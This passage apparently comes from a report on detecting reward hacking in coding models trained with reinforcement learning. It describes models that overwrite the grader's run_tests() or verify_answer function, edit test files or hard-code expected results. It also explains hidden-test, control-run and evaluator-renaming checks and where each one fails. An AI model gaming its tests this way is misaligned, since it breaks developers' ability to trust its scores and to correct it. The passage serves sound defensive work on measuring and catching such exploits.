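The log-ratio of the rewarded pass rate to the hidden one is then 0 in the honest run and 1.61 in the exploiting run. For the trained models in the earlier experiment, it would be between 1.6 and 1.9, depending on how many of the remaining 7 per cent of answers were correct. The plain difference between the two pass rates works just as well and is still defined when no program passes. During training, EleutherAI logged the difference between the rewards from a secure grader and an insecure one.

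A gap between the two pass rates can appear even when the model hasn't tampered with anything. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) points out that ordinary test suites for code accept some wrong programs, and accept the same ones every time. Such programs would pass the rewarded tests and fail stricter hidden ones. A developer should therefore measure the gap before training and watch whether it grows.

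Hidden tests seem less useful for judging individual answers. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark in which coding agents can edit the test files or hard-code the expected results. It compared hidden tests, AI judges and a check for edited test files as ways of detecting this. The judges were very good at recognising clear cases, while hidden tests improved detection only minimally. One likely reason is that a program can fail a hidden test because of an honest mistake. A model can also solve a problem and replace the tests in the same answer, as happened in the 14 per cent of answers above.

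### A second run without the loophole

Wong and colleagues also trained the model with the loophole removed. If two runs use the same problems and settings, and the correctness term rises much higher in the run with the loophole, the loophole probably caused the difference. Hacking can begin at different times in different runs, so the comparison needs several runs of each kind.

Zhang uses a similar design for weak test suites. Two sets of runs have the same tasks, random seeds and computing budget, and differ only in the tests that supply the reward. Zhang also preregistered the study, which guards against choosing a threshold after seeing which runs hacked. Separating the legitimate and collapsed brevity runs described earlier would have required choosing a threshold that way.

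A developer has to know about a loophole to remove it, and would then normally remove it from the main run as well, so the comparison is more useful when one change closes many possible loopholes at once. For example, running the grader in a separate process protects all its functions, including ones that nobody expected the model to replace. If that is too slow for the whole of training, the developer could still use a short comparison run to check whether it makes a difference. One full run of this small model takes 8 to 12 hours on a single H200 chip, but a second full run of a frontier model would cost far more.

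### Changing the evaluator

A stress test changes the evaluator in a way that should not affect a real solution, then checks whether the score drops. The result depends heavily on which change is made. Wong and colleagues tested their trained models with other names for the evaluation function, such as verify_answer. The prompt gave the new name, and the models overwrote the function of that name, so a developer who looked only at the score would have seen no drop.

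A more revealing test would leave run_tests() in the prompt but have the grader call a function with a different, secret name, so the model's replacement would have no effect. In the invented example, the exploiting model's pass rate would fall from 50 to 10 per cent, while the other model's would stay at 50. This test detects only exploits that depend on the function's name, so a program with hard-coded results would still pass. Changing the test inputs would catch that program but might miss a replaced function.

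Some changes also affect honest programs, since new inputs may expose ordinary bugs and a shorter time limit may reject correct but slow solutions. Suppose that, among answers that passed the original tests, a stress test rejects 80 per cent of hacks and 5 per cent of honest programs. Hacks then make up only 1.6 per cent of the rejected answers if one passing answer in 1,000 is a hack, but 94 per cent if half are.

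The same test can therefore be nearly useless for flagging individual answers early in training and quite reliable later. Comparing pass rates over a whole batch reduces this problem, because the developer can measure the normal 5 per cent loss on a trusted model and look for a larger drop. But with one hack per 1,000 passing answers, the expected loss rises only from 5 to 5.1 per cent, so the comparison would not detect the exploit until it had spread.
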